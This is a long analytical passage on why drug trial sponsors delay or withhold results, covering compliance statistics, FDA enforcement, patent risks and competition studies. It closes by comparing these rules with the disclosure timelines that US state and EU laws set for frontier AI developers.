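To test the model, Cunningham and colleagues compared company trials before and after the 2016 rule, which took effect in January 2017. The first three rows of the table group trials by completion date, and the others mostly by start date.

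| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials with results public within two years | 68% | 78% |
| Successful phase 2 trials with results public within two years | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful phase 2 trials with results public within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the drug within a year | Almost 70% | Under 50% |
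| Open sites two years into a phase 2 cancer trial | About 8 | Under 4 |

Sites are the hospitals and clinics where a trial treats its participants, so opening fewer of them usually slows recruitment. A company that had decided to wait for others' results would probably open fewer sites.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as rising costs or a change in the kind of drug being tested, and the researchers call these patterns "merely suggestive". Two other findings strengthen their case. Trials run by universities and other non-commercial sponsors also reported results much more often after the rule, but showed little sign of slowing down. Among company trials, the slowdown was greater where more trials of similar drugs had finished but not yet reported, and a company deciding whether to wait would care about those trials in particular.

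The size of the slowdown is still hard to explain. The rule raised the share of phase 2 trials with public results by ten percentage points. In the worked example, raising the chance of seeing a rival's result from 68 to 78 per cent adds less than $2 million to the value of waiting, which would change few decisions. Trial sites halved over the same period. Completion also began to slow for trials started in 2015 and 2016. The researchers attribute this to companies anticipating the rule, but a trend unrelated to disclosure would look the same.

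Krieger's view of the industry suggests otherwise. He chose to study drug development partly because long timelines, expensive trials and strong patents leave companies "very little incentive" to wait and see how competitors fare. A patent loses value with each month of waiting, which the model captures only as a general cost of delay. But Krieger studied projects that were already under way, and a company could well finish a trial it has started while putting off the next one.

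If Cunningham and colleagues are right, patients get some drugs later because companies hold back in the hope of learning from others. In 2005, companies had raised a somewhat different concern, that disclosure would deter investment because others would copy them. Letting one sponsor keep its results secret would do little to change its own wish to wait, because that depends on what its rivals disclose.

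The model implies that full disclosure is not always best for society, especially when an effective drug is very valuable and delay is harmful. But it counts only company profits and the benefit of successful drugs. It leaves out volunteers who test drugs that another company already knows are dangerous or useless, and doctors who use trial results to treat patients now.

### What sponsors do when competition rises

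Companies' own decisions show whether they believe disclosure harms them, even if nobody can measure the harm. In *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, Kao (2022) searched registries, journals and conferences for the results of trials that began between 2007 and 2019. She looked at how companies' disclosure changed when the FDA approved a rival's drug for the same disease under priority review, a faster process for drugs that promise a significant improvement. A company can't easily predict the date of a rival's approval, so a change in its disclosure just afterwards is probably a reaction to the competition.

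After such an approval, companies were 13 per cent less likely to report their results. Kao kept this estimate in the published version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (2025). Companies in more competitive markets also reported later when they did report, and designed trials that would reveal less to rivals. In the 2022 version, Kao found little evidence that companies reported less because competition had left them with worse drugs and therefore worse results. Reporting fell for both strong and weak projects.

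So companies act as if disclosure helps rivals, but that doesn't show that they are right or that what they are protecting deserves protection. Kao gives the example of Vioxx, a Merck painkiller with annual sales of $2.5 billion when the company withdrew it over heart risks. Merck had found the raised risk of heart attacks years earlier and, in her account, withheld the findings because it feared Vioxx would compare badly with Pfizer's Celebrex. Pfizer could have used the findings, but only by telling doctors something true that they needed to know. A company may count that as competitive harm, but regulators should not treat it as a reason to delay disclosure.

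Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?*, found that companies were more likely to abandon a trial when more of their peers had disclosed results of closely related trials, which agrees with Krieger. Companies were also less likely to disclose their own results when more peers had done so, and the effect was stronger where more trials were competing. An earlier version of the paper, which drew on 5,035 trials by US companies from 2007 to 2014, found that companies that did disclose were more likely to do so late if their peers had already published.

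Each disclosure gave other companies something to learn from and seems to have made them less willing to disclose in return. This casts doubt on WHO officials' 2006 assurance that nobody would gain an advantage if everyone disclosed the same items.

A 2025 research summary, Rotterdam School of Management's *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures*, reports that drug companies tend to post outcomes on the registry sooner when competition intensifies, but that some make small changes to trial data or its presentation that can obscure important findings. Research by Capkun's team may help explain this pattern. HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation* reports that strong competition lowers disclosure unless a company is in the lead. A leader may want investors and doctors to know that it is ahead, while the companies behind it have more reason to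 stay quiet. The two groups also measured different kinds of competition, so their findings may not conflict.

### When registration can cost a patent

The patent argument is more specific than the argument about copying. In 2005, BIO warned that a registry entry could become prior art against the company's own later patent application. That risk depends on what the company wants to patent and when it applies.

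Companies normally apply for a patent on a new compound well before they test it in people, so a registry entry comes too late to threaten that patent. The entry can threaten patents on later inventions, such as a new dose, a new use or a combination with another drug. Suppose a company registers a trial of a new dose in March 2026 and the entry appears in April. US law disregards an inventor's own disclosure for one year, so the company has until April 2027 to apply there. European law has no such grace period, so the company must apply before the entry appears. If the trial results arrive in 2028, the company cannot wait for them without missing both deadlines.

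A company that misses these filing deadlines does not automatically lose its patent, because the registry entry discloses a plan and the company wants to patent a treatment that works. A challenger would have to show that the entry already described the invention, or made it obvious to an expert that the new dose would succeed. Only about a quarter to a third of drugs that enter phase 2 show enough promise to continue, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so an expert reading a phase 2 entry would often have no strong reason to expect success. The risk is greater if an earlier article reported good results at a similar dose, because a court can consider the two documents together.

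In the United States, a company can avoid much of the lost patent term that IFPMA's Guy Willis complained of by filing a provisional patent application before it registers the trial. The provisional application secures the filing date for a year without starting the patent term. The company can't file much earlier than that, because an application with no data may fail for lack of evidence that the invention works. In practice, its lawyers need to read the protocol before its staff register the trial.

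Posting results creates a smaller version of the same risk. A company sees its results first and has at least a year in the United States to apply for a patent on whatever they show. But posted results become prior art against inventions the company has not made yet, such as a better dose suggested by the same data. Kao found that companies in competitive markets were more likely to delay their results to protect future patents from challenge. Her study doesn't show how many patents these delays saved, or how many companies lost a patent because of a registry entry.

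### What rivals know already

A registry can harm a company only if rivals learn something from it that they would not otherwise have learned in time. Drug companies have many other ways to watch each other, including subscriptions to the same commercial databases that researchers use. Hsu and colleagues took their data from BioMedTracker, which collects news of drug projects from company filings, press releases, calls with investors, medical conferences and direct contact with companies, as well as from ClinicalTrials.gov. Cunningham and colleagues bought theirs from Informa, whose databases also cover patent filings, regulators' reports and the medical literature.

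Listed US companies must also report major events to investors. *Counterpoised Disclosure* (Enache, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied the filings in which biotechnology firms announce milestones such as an FDA decision on a drug. Firms often voluntarily release other information at the same time to soften the effect of bad news, which gives rivals even more information.

Hsu and colleagues point out that before the Act, BioMedTracker's sources mostly recorded that a project had started or stopped, without the trial's design or detailed results. Companies also announce good news more readily than bad, and most of the extra reporting after the 2016 rule came from failures. So rivals mainly learned from the rule which approaches had not worked. This helps them avoid the same mistakes, but it is of little use to a company that wants to copy a successful drug.

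The benefit is also uneven. Hsu and colleagues found that companies with strong development records hardly reacted to rivals' failures after the Act, perhaps because they already knew enough about their prospects. A large company with analysts and subscriptions probably learns less from a free registry than a small one. Doctors and patients, who rarely buy subscriptions, have the most to gain.

BIO warned in 2005 that disclosure would scare off the investors small firms depend on. The evidence is thin and mixed. Hsu and colleagues found that companies short of money cut more projects after the Act, but could measure this only for listed companies, which excludes the young, privately funded firms BIO had in mind. They also cite Aghamolla and Thakor's finding that private firms became more likely to go public after the Act. One possible reason is that investors prefer companies whose competitors'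 results they can check.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns registration, the subject of the 2005 dispute. None of these studies isolates what rivals gain from seeing the five disputed items at the start of a trial. Researchers could use the 2005 records to check whether rivals started more trials of similar drugs after Merck began naming the drugs it had hidden, and whether any rival reached the market first.

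## Did companies meet the deadlines, and how did they use the delays?

Most trials that US law covers have missed the one-year deadline for results, although about 70 per cent posted some results eventually. Companies have generally done better than universities, which is evidence against the view that commercial secrecy is the main cause of lateness.

### Counting late trials

To count late trials, researchers first have to work out which trials the law covers. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and most of them are not legally required to post results, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The exempt studies include phase 1 drug trials, feasibility trials of devices, and observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment. Outsiders have to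 estimate which trials are covered because the public record omits some of the fields needed to tell.

Two studies found lower compliance in trials funded by NIH and other government bodies than in trials funded by companies, according to *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*. Anderson and colleagues published one in 2015, when only the 2007 Act applied. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the other in 2020, on the first trials due under the 2016 rule. Using data from September 2019, they found that sponsors had met the deadline for 1,722 of 4,209 trials.

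DeVito and Goldacre, two members of that team, repeated the exercise with data from 18 January 2021, four years after the rule took effect. *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* identified 27,645 trials that the rule covered, of which 8,863 had results due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 3,499 of these and late for 2,600, and had reported none for the other 2,764.

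In 2026 the FDA published an estimate that 29.6 per cent of studies "highly likely" to be required to report results, and past their deadline, had none in the registry. A widely used independent tracker put the figure at 21.5 per cent, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, a page by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting.

| Count | Trials | Results on time | Results at any time |
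|---|---|---|---|
| DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, September 2019 | 4,209 due | 40.9% | Not given |
| DeVito and Goldacre, January 2021 | 8,863 due | 39.5% | 68.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | Highly likely to be covered and past deadline | Not given | 70.4% |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | Due, by its own rules | Not given | 78.5% |

The counts in the table define their samples differently, so they do not show a trend. The two 2026 figures are eight points apart, a wider gap than the one between the 2021 figure and the FDA's estimate. Some of the difference may come from trials with delay certificates, which can lawfully go almost three years without reporting results. The FDA said in its news release that it counted trials past their deadline, but in an email to Undark magazine, which TranspariMED quotes, it described searching for trials more than a year past primary completion. If the agency did not remove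 trials with valid certificates, its estimate of 29.6 per cent is too high.

### Who was late

DeVito and Goldacre broke down the 2021 figures by type of sponsor, phase and the number of trials each sponsor had registered. The figure for sponsors other than companies comes from subtracting the companies' trials from the total.

| Group | Trials due | Results on time |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3,951 | 45.2% |
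| Universities, public bodies and others | 4,912 | 34.9% |
| Phase 2, including combined phase 1 and 2 | 3,487 | 41.8% |
| Phase 3 and 4, including combined phase 2 and 3 | 1,770 | 49.1% |
| No phase, typically devices | 3,606 | 32.6% |
| Sponsors with 1 to 11 registered trials | 2,357 | 19.4% |
| Sponsors with 12 to 220 | 2,390 | 29.7% |
| Sponsors with 221 to 987 | 2,102 | 47.2% |
| Sponsors with 988 or more | 2,014 | 66.5% |

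Companies did about ten points better than other sponsors, while the most experienced sponsors did 47 points better than the least experienced. In this respect, a small biotechnology firm and a small hospital are probably more like each other than like Pfizer.

Sponsors did much better at registration, the subject of the 2005 dispute. They registered 88.4 per cent of covered trials within 21 days of the first enrolment, and companies registered 91.9 per cent of theirs. But half of the late registrations were more than 111 days late, by which time a short trial may have collected a lot of data.

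Companies' lead in reporting results does not extend to cancer trials. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* found that 64.0 per cent of NIH-funded trials had reported results, compared with 55.8 per cent of industry-funded ones. The researchers link the higher NIH rate to the agency's policy that every trial it sponsors must report, including phase 1 trials that the law exempts.

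### How sponsors used the delays

DeVito and Goldacre found 1,354 trials whose sponsors had asked for a delay certificate, which postpones results by up to two years while a product is still headed for approval. Companies ran 1,204 of these trials, or 89 per cent. They had about three certificates for every ten company trials with results due, although the two groups may overlap. Other sponsors had 150 certificates and 4,912 trials with results due, as expected, since universities rarely take a product to approval. Nearly half of the certificates were for phase 2 trials.

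Sponsors must file a certificate before the one-year deadline, but a third (461) filed late, by a median of 72 days. Companies did only slightly better than average. Almost half of sponsors with 11 or fewer registered trials filed late, compared with 13 per cent of the most experienced.

The registry's software made this mistake easy because it accepted late certificates and gave the trial a new due date. The FDA acknowledged this in a November 2020 letter to one sponsor. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, obtained the letter under the Freedom of Information Act and quotes it in *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*. A sponsor could therefore see a future due date in its record when its results were already legally overdue. In January 2021 the registry reminded users of the real deadline.

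These late requests do not appear strategic. The sponsors wanted a certificate's protection, apparently qualified for it, and lost it by missing the deadline. Some may have filed only after someone noticed they were late.

It is harder to tell whether sponsors post results once their certificates expire. The sponsor of a trial that finished in late January 2017 could postpone its results until January 2020 at the latest, so some certificates had expired by the time DeVito and Goldacre collected their data. But they measured whether sponsors requested certificates in time, and did not report separately on trials whose certificates had expired. Their figures therefore don't show how many companies reported after a two-year delay and how many kept waiting.

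Delayed posting for devices is even harder to study from outside. If a device is still unapproved when the trial's results appear, NIH publishes the hidden registration with them. A sponsor that ignores the results deadline can therefore keep the trial itself hidden too. DeVito and Goldacre used a public download, so their 32.6 per cent for trials without a phase excludes any hidden device trials, including those with overdue results. NIH holds the unpublished registrations and could count them.

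### Seife v. HHS and the older trials

The 2019 and 2021 counts include only trials that reached primary completion after the 2016 rule took effect on 18 January 2017. For earlier trials, sponsors and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) disagreed with transparency campaigners about whether the law required sponsors to report results at all.

The dispute was over the Act's 30-day deadline after a product's first approval, which matters because companies run the main trials of a new drug before approval. *Clinical Trial Data Reporting*, a 2021 law journal article by Patel, describes HHS's 2016 decision that sponsors owed no results for these pre-approval trials if the trials had finished before the new rule took effect. If a company finished testing a drug in 2013 and the FDA approved it in 2015, for example, doctors could prescribe the drug for decades without the results of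 those trials ever appearing in the registry.

In December 2018, the professor Charles Seife and the researcher Peter Lurie sued HHS, NIH and the FDA. Seife had used trial data to identify six drugs that stayed on the market despite fraudulent trials. On 24 February 2020, a federal judge in New York ruled in favour of Seife and Lurie, so sponsors had to post results for the older trials once the FDA approved the product. Records that had complied with the law could now count as noncompliant, according to *New FDA Guidance on Penalties Relating to ClinicalTrials.gov*, a note from Certara, which advises drug developers.

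Even after the ruling, a sponsor has no duty to submit results from a trial that finished before 18 January 2017 if the FDA has never approved the product, as the FDA (2024) confirmed in its reply to a petition from UAEM. This exempts trials of most drugs that failed in the Act's first decade. Companies now testing similar compounds, and their volunteers, have the most to learn from those trials.

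### Pre-notices, notices and fines

The FDA finds late trials mainly with software that searches ClinicalTrials.gov and the agency's own files. No algorithm can reliably tell which trials the law covers, so staff must also read unpublished documents. The agency also checks compliance when it inspects sponsors. It told UAEM that more than 430 inspections between 2017 and October 2023 had found few breaches. That is hard to reconcile with the registry figures, unless inspectors mostly visit better-organised sponsors or sponsors fix problems during inspections. The FDA did say that sponsors fixed most potential violations quickly.

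If results appear to be overdue, the FDA sends the sponsor a letter, called a pre-notice, to ask it to correct the record and tell it that the agency will check again after 30 days. In practice, the FDA gives sponsors more time if they are working on the problem. If it then determines that the sponsor has broken the law, it must issue a notice of noncompliance. The FDA publishes the notice, and NIH adds it to the trial's registry entry. The sponsor has 30 days to comply. After that, under guidance issued in 2020, the FDA "generally intends to seek civil money penalties", according to RAPS, the association for regulatory professionals.

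The maximum fine is $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 a day if the violation continues, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). A sponsor that remained in violation for 100 days after the 30-day correction period could owe $1.01 million. That would hurt a small biotechnology company but have little effect on a large one.

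To collect a fine, the FDA has to prove the violation at a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the sponsor can appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court. MedPath's *FDA Increases Scrutiny on Clinical Trial Data Reporting* also raises doubt about whether the agency can still impose fines through its own hearings. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the securities regulator accuses of fraud are entitled to a jury trial before they can be fined. It is unsettled whether this right extends to fines for missing trial reports.

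The table shows how often the agencies have used each measure.

| Measure | Use so far |
|---|---|
| FDA pre-notice | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| FDA notice of noncompliance | Eight from April 2021 to July 2026; two more companies received letters in October 2026 |
| FDA fine | None |
| NIH letter about potential noncompliance | 317 by February 2023 |
| NIH withholding new research approval | Two investigators, April 2023 |
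| FDA reminder message | More than 2,200 recipients on 30 March 2026 |

The FDA has become more active, though from a very low base. It sent 58 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2021, 57 of them about missing results, according to RAPS. It sent 39 in 2023 alone, according to *Open Up Your Eyes*, a bulletin from the law firm AGG. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) puts the total at 232 by 24 April 2026. UAEM had asked for at least 250 a year. The FDA agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to commit to a number, saying that it had to weigh this work against inspections and other programmes that affect public health more directly.

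UAEM and the FDA also disagreed about which trials to pursue first. UAEM wanted the agency to start with NIH-funded trials of approved products, since doctors are already prescribing them. The FDA gives priority to unapproved products, partly because the public can already read the agency's reviews and labelling for approved ones. But for a new use that the FDA has never reviewed, such as paroxetine for depressed children, the labelling won't contain the evidence from undisclosed trials.

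The FDA sent its first notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the Act. The agency's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists seven more up to July 2026. The eight recipients are five companies, a foundation and two doctors, and none is a large drug maker. The list gives the date of a response letter for six of them, between three and a half and ten months after the notice. It shows no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

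The $46 billion in fines that UAEM says the FDA has failed to collect is a misleading measure of money owed. A sponsor becomes liable for a fine only if it fails to act within 30 days of a notice. At the time, the FDA had issued five notices, all of which it later described as resolved.

When NIH funds a trial, it can also penalize failure to report results on time by withholding grant money. In 2022 the HHS inspector general audited 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020, and found that sponsors had reported more than half of them late or not at all. NIH had kept funding new research by people who hadn't reported their last trial. NIH promised to improve, and in April 2023 it withheld approval of new research from two investigators. UAEM counts those as the only two cases.

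### The messages of 30 March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not passed the registry's quality checks. Before that, it had sent 232 pre-notices in 13 years. The agency could contact so many at once because it did not first establish that the law covered each trial. It told Undark that it used "broad, automated email" instead of reviewing each case. The recipients included sponsors of publicly funded trials, and some may not have been required to report results.

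These messages were reminders with no legal effect, as National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes, and did not start any 30-day clock. TranspariMED had suggested the approach to the FDA. Its founder, Till Bruckner, expects sponsors to post hundreds of missing results, which he argues would also leave staff fewer trials to review by hand. Christopher Morten, the law professor behind UAEM's petition, feared the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to start imposing fines.

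TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and check which have since reported. The FDA could also publish this check. Until somebody does, the campaign is hard to judge. The October letters show at least that the agency kept sending formal warnings after the reminders.

### Do sponsors know what they owe?

Sponsors may report late because they don't know that the law covers them. This explanation has some support. The FDA itself needs unpublished documents to decide whether the law covers a sponsor, and UAEM's documents include an email from a sponsor asking whether two months would count as reporting "promptly", the word in its pre-notice.

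But a sponsor can use its own documents and an NIH checklist to work out whether its trial is covered. Trials that began on or after 18 January 2017 also have a clearer status in the registry, because their sponsors had to supply the details that determine coverage. Yet in DeVito and Goldacre's figures, their results were on time less often than those of older trials (37.0 per cent against 41.0 per cent), even though sponsors registered the newer trials more punctually. If confusion about coverage were the main problem, the newer trials should have done better. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in other ways, since a trial that began after January 2017 and had results due by January 2021 must have been fairly short. But it does not support the idea that clearer rules were enough.

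### Cost and organisation

Reporting takes staff time, and someone has to keep track of the deadline. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review list the usual failures: sponsors do not track when trials finish, trial sites are slow to complete their data, and sponsors and contractors don't agree on who will submit. Experienced sponsors have departments to handle this, while a doctor running one trial does not. This is consistent with the finding that sponsors with more registered trials report on time much more often.

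Universities were badly prepared for the 2016 rule. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, published in 2018, reported a survey in which only 43 per cent of academic organisations had a policy on registering trials and 35 per cent had one on reporting results. Some have since improved quickly. In *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2018), Patton, Basaca and Brown, who worked at Stanford's medical school, described a "dramatic turnaround" there within 17 months, after the school set up a central office and began sending department chairs regular compliance reports.

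UAEM saw similar changes elsewhere. In 2019 it reported that 27 of 40 leading US research universities had broken the reporting rules and that 140 of their trials, or 31 per cent, had no reported results. Two years later, compliance had risen from 16.7 to 100 per cent at Columbia and from 30 to 100 per cent at Northwestern. UAEM credits public pressure, including its own report, though the universities may have been fixing the problem anyway. Either way, a university that can clear its backlog in two years had the resources to report on time. The work was modest, but nobody had been made responsible for it.

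### Weak penalties and Patel's dilemma

The few sponsors that get letters from the FDA nearly always comply. More than 90 per cent of pre-notice recipients submitted the missing information, as did every recipient of a notice up to early 2023. The FDA takes this as proof that voluntary compliance is enough, while UAEM says it proves that the FDA should send many more letters. UAEM's argument is stronger. If a letter nearly always produces the results, the sponsors already had them or could prepare them, and were waiting to be asked. Many of the sponsors that got no letter had no particular reason to expect one.

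The response might be weaker if the agency wrote to everyone, because the threat of further action would be less credible. Some sponsors also no longer exist. The FDA closes their cases administratively, and the results are probably lost.

Patel's theory is that sponsors wait because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, though all would gain by cooperating. Suppose that seeing a rival's results is worth $3 million to a company, and that publishing its own costs it $1 million in staff time and lost secrecy. If two companies both publish, each is $2 million better off. If only one publishes, it loses $1 million and the other gains $3 million. Each company therefore does better by withholding, but if both withhold, neither gains anything. Patel adds that others, such as doctors and patients, lose too.

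In this example, a company would publish if it expected to pay more than $1 million for withholding. But the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined, and in almost two decades the FDA has not fined anyone.

Kao found that companies disclose less when competition rises, which fits Patel's account. Capkun and colleagues found that companies disclose less once more of their peers have disclosed. This fits less well, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would withhold information regardless of what its peers did. Their finding suggests instead that companies see less reason to contribute once they have learned what they need from others.

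The theory is weaker at explaining why so many results went unreported. If most sponsors were withholding results because they benefited from secrecy, nine in ten recipients should not have reported after a letter they could have ignored for months without penalty. The sponsors with the least to gain from secrecy should also have reported most reliably, but they did not.

### Does commercial secrecy explain late reporting?

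Universities and other non-commercial sponsors met the deadline for only 34.9 per cent of their trials. Commercial interests can't explain most of the shortfall, though some of these sponsors have patents to protect or commercial partners to please. According to TranspariMED, academics rarely conceal results deliberately. They have little career incentive to write up a trial that failed to help patients, so they move on to the next one.

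The things that make universities late, such as staff changing jobs and losing track of dates, must also affect companies. The natural way to estimate the effect of secrecy is therefore to check whether companies are later than universities, and in the overall figures they are not. But companies may have both more to hide and better staff for meeting deadlines, in which case the better staffing would mask the effect of secrecy.

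Certificates are better evidence of commercial delay than late results are. A company that wants to protect the results of an unapproved drug can lawfully delay reporting them by filing a certificate, and companies did this for about 1,200 trials. Some late results may therefore come from companies that had no right to a certificate, for example because the trial tested an approved use of a drug already on sale. The commercial argument for delay is weakest in those cases, since the drug is public and patients are taking it. But a company whose best-selling drug has just done badly in a trial has an obvious reason to be slow, as Merck had with Vioxx.

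Unfavourable results appear less often than favourable ones. Cunningham and colleagues found this for companies' phase 2 trials even after the 2016 rule. Part of the gap must be deliberate, because forgetfulness alone would affect good and bad results equally. However, a company that abandons a drug may also disband the team that would have reported on it.

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" when he announced the March messages, and mentioned their share prices. The FDA did not say in its release how many of the missing results belonged to companies, or how many came from failed trials. It is well placed to find out, because it holds unpublished data on many of these drugs and could compare the results sponsors posted with those they did not.

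## When must frontier AI developers disclose what their models can do?

Deadlines for disclosing drug trials run from enrolment, collection of the last data on the main outcome, or approval of the drug. The main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, mostly don't require public disclosure until the developer releases the model. A company can finish training a model, find that it has a dangerous ability and use it internally for months before any of these laws requires it to tell the public. Governments may learn earlier, but in confidence.

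California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought New York's wording so close to California's that a developer can largely use the same report for both states.

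All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They put the heaviest duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The laws define that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm to which the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

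The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act states its duties broadly, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) supplies most of the deadlines. Companies may decline to sign the code, but they must then satisfy the Commission's AI Office in some other way. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, lists when the duties begin.

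| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Due when training crosses the threshold | Nothing about the model | Nothing about the model | Nothing about the model | Notice to the Commission within two weeks |
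| Due during internal use | Summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees | No separate report |
| Due at release | Public report, before or with the release | Public report, before or with the release | Public report, before or with the release | Full report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the EU market |
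| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general | AI Office |
| What the public sees | Framework and release reports | Framework and release reports | Framework, release reports and redacted audits | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
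| Permitted redaction | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security; the developer must describe and justify it | As in California | As in California | None for the AI Office, unless national security law requires it; sensitive commercial information may come out of public summaries |
| Permitted delay at release | None | None | None | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report and the AI Office's acceptance of good faith |
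| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |

### Release as the trigger

The state laws require a large developer's release report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the document that developers often publish with a new model, can serve as the report. A developer that trains an equally powerful model but earns less than $500 million only has to publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses. It could release a model with a dangerous ability and lawfully omit that ability from its report.

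The California Legislature's *SB 53 Bill Analysis* summarised the duty as publishing a report before deploying a model. The enacted text requires publication "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the report can appear at the same time as the model. In that case, outside experts have no time to examine the developer's claims before people start using the model.

Whether a developer must publish a report depends largely on the word "deploy", which the state laws define as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer's own staff are not a third party, so internal use does not count, however extensive. Giving the model to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count either, and Illinois adds "researching" to that exception. A developer can therefore send a model to outside testers for months without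 having to publish a report. This is sensible, since the report is supposed to include what the testers find.

A developer must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. The developer must explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Companies often improve a model through a series of smaller updates, so they may have considerable control over how often they report.

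A developer can change its framework before the public finds out. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1 May and finds that it exceeds a limit in the framework. The developer raises the limit on 2 May and releases the model on 3 May. The release report is due on 3 May, but the revised framework and the reason for revising it are not due until 1 June. For four weeks, readers might see that the model met the company's limits without knowing that the company had raised one of them. Trial registration is meant to prevent the equivalent change in drug trials, where researchers switch the primary outcome after seeing the results.

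Europe has stricter rules for changes to models. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for accepting the model's risks, it must finish a new assessment and update its report before putting the change on the market. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months. The signatory can skip that update if the model's abilities haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed.

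New York and Illinois can fine a developer for publishing late, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, depending on severity. These fines do not grow with each day of delay, whereas fines for missing trial results can. A developer with billions in revenue might be willing to pay $1 million to publish a month late, though a court could treat a deliberate delay as a severe violation or as several violations.

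### What governments learn before release

The EU is the only one of the four to require a notice tied to training. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it can come during training, when the developer may not yet know what the model can do.

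The code also requires signatories to complete a framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives it unredacted within five business days. For each risk that a company divides into levels, it must estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached. This is the closest any of the four laws comes to trial registration, because the company records what it expects before it has the result. But the forecast goes to a regulator, and the public may never see it.

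New York and Illinois require large developers to file a "disclosure statement" before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement registers the company and lists its names, offices, main owners and contacts. Neither state asks for the name of a model in training, its size or the tests the company plans to run.

The states learn about unreleased models from quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets a developer choose a different reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change. The summaries are exempt from public records laws, so the public can't tell whether a developer filed one or what it reported. A company may never publish a report on a model that it uses internally and then abandons, much as results for failed drugs could once stay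 private permanently.

Incident reports also go to governments first. All three states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The states' annual reports to legislators will contain only anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. They begin in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois, so an incident in Illinois in early 2027 might not appear in a report for two years.

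### Redaction and permitted delay

Under the state laws, developers decide what to redact without needing an official's approval. They may remove what is "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Frontier developers justify their redactions only to readers who can't see the removed passages, whereas the European courts required drug companies to explain to EMA how disclosing a specific passage would harm them.

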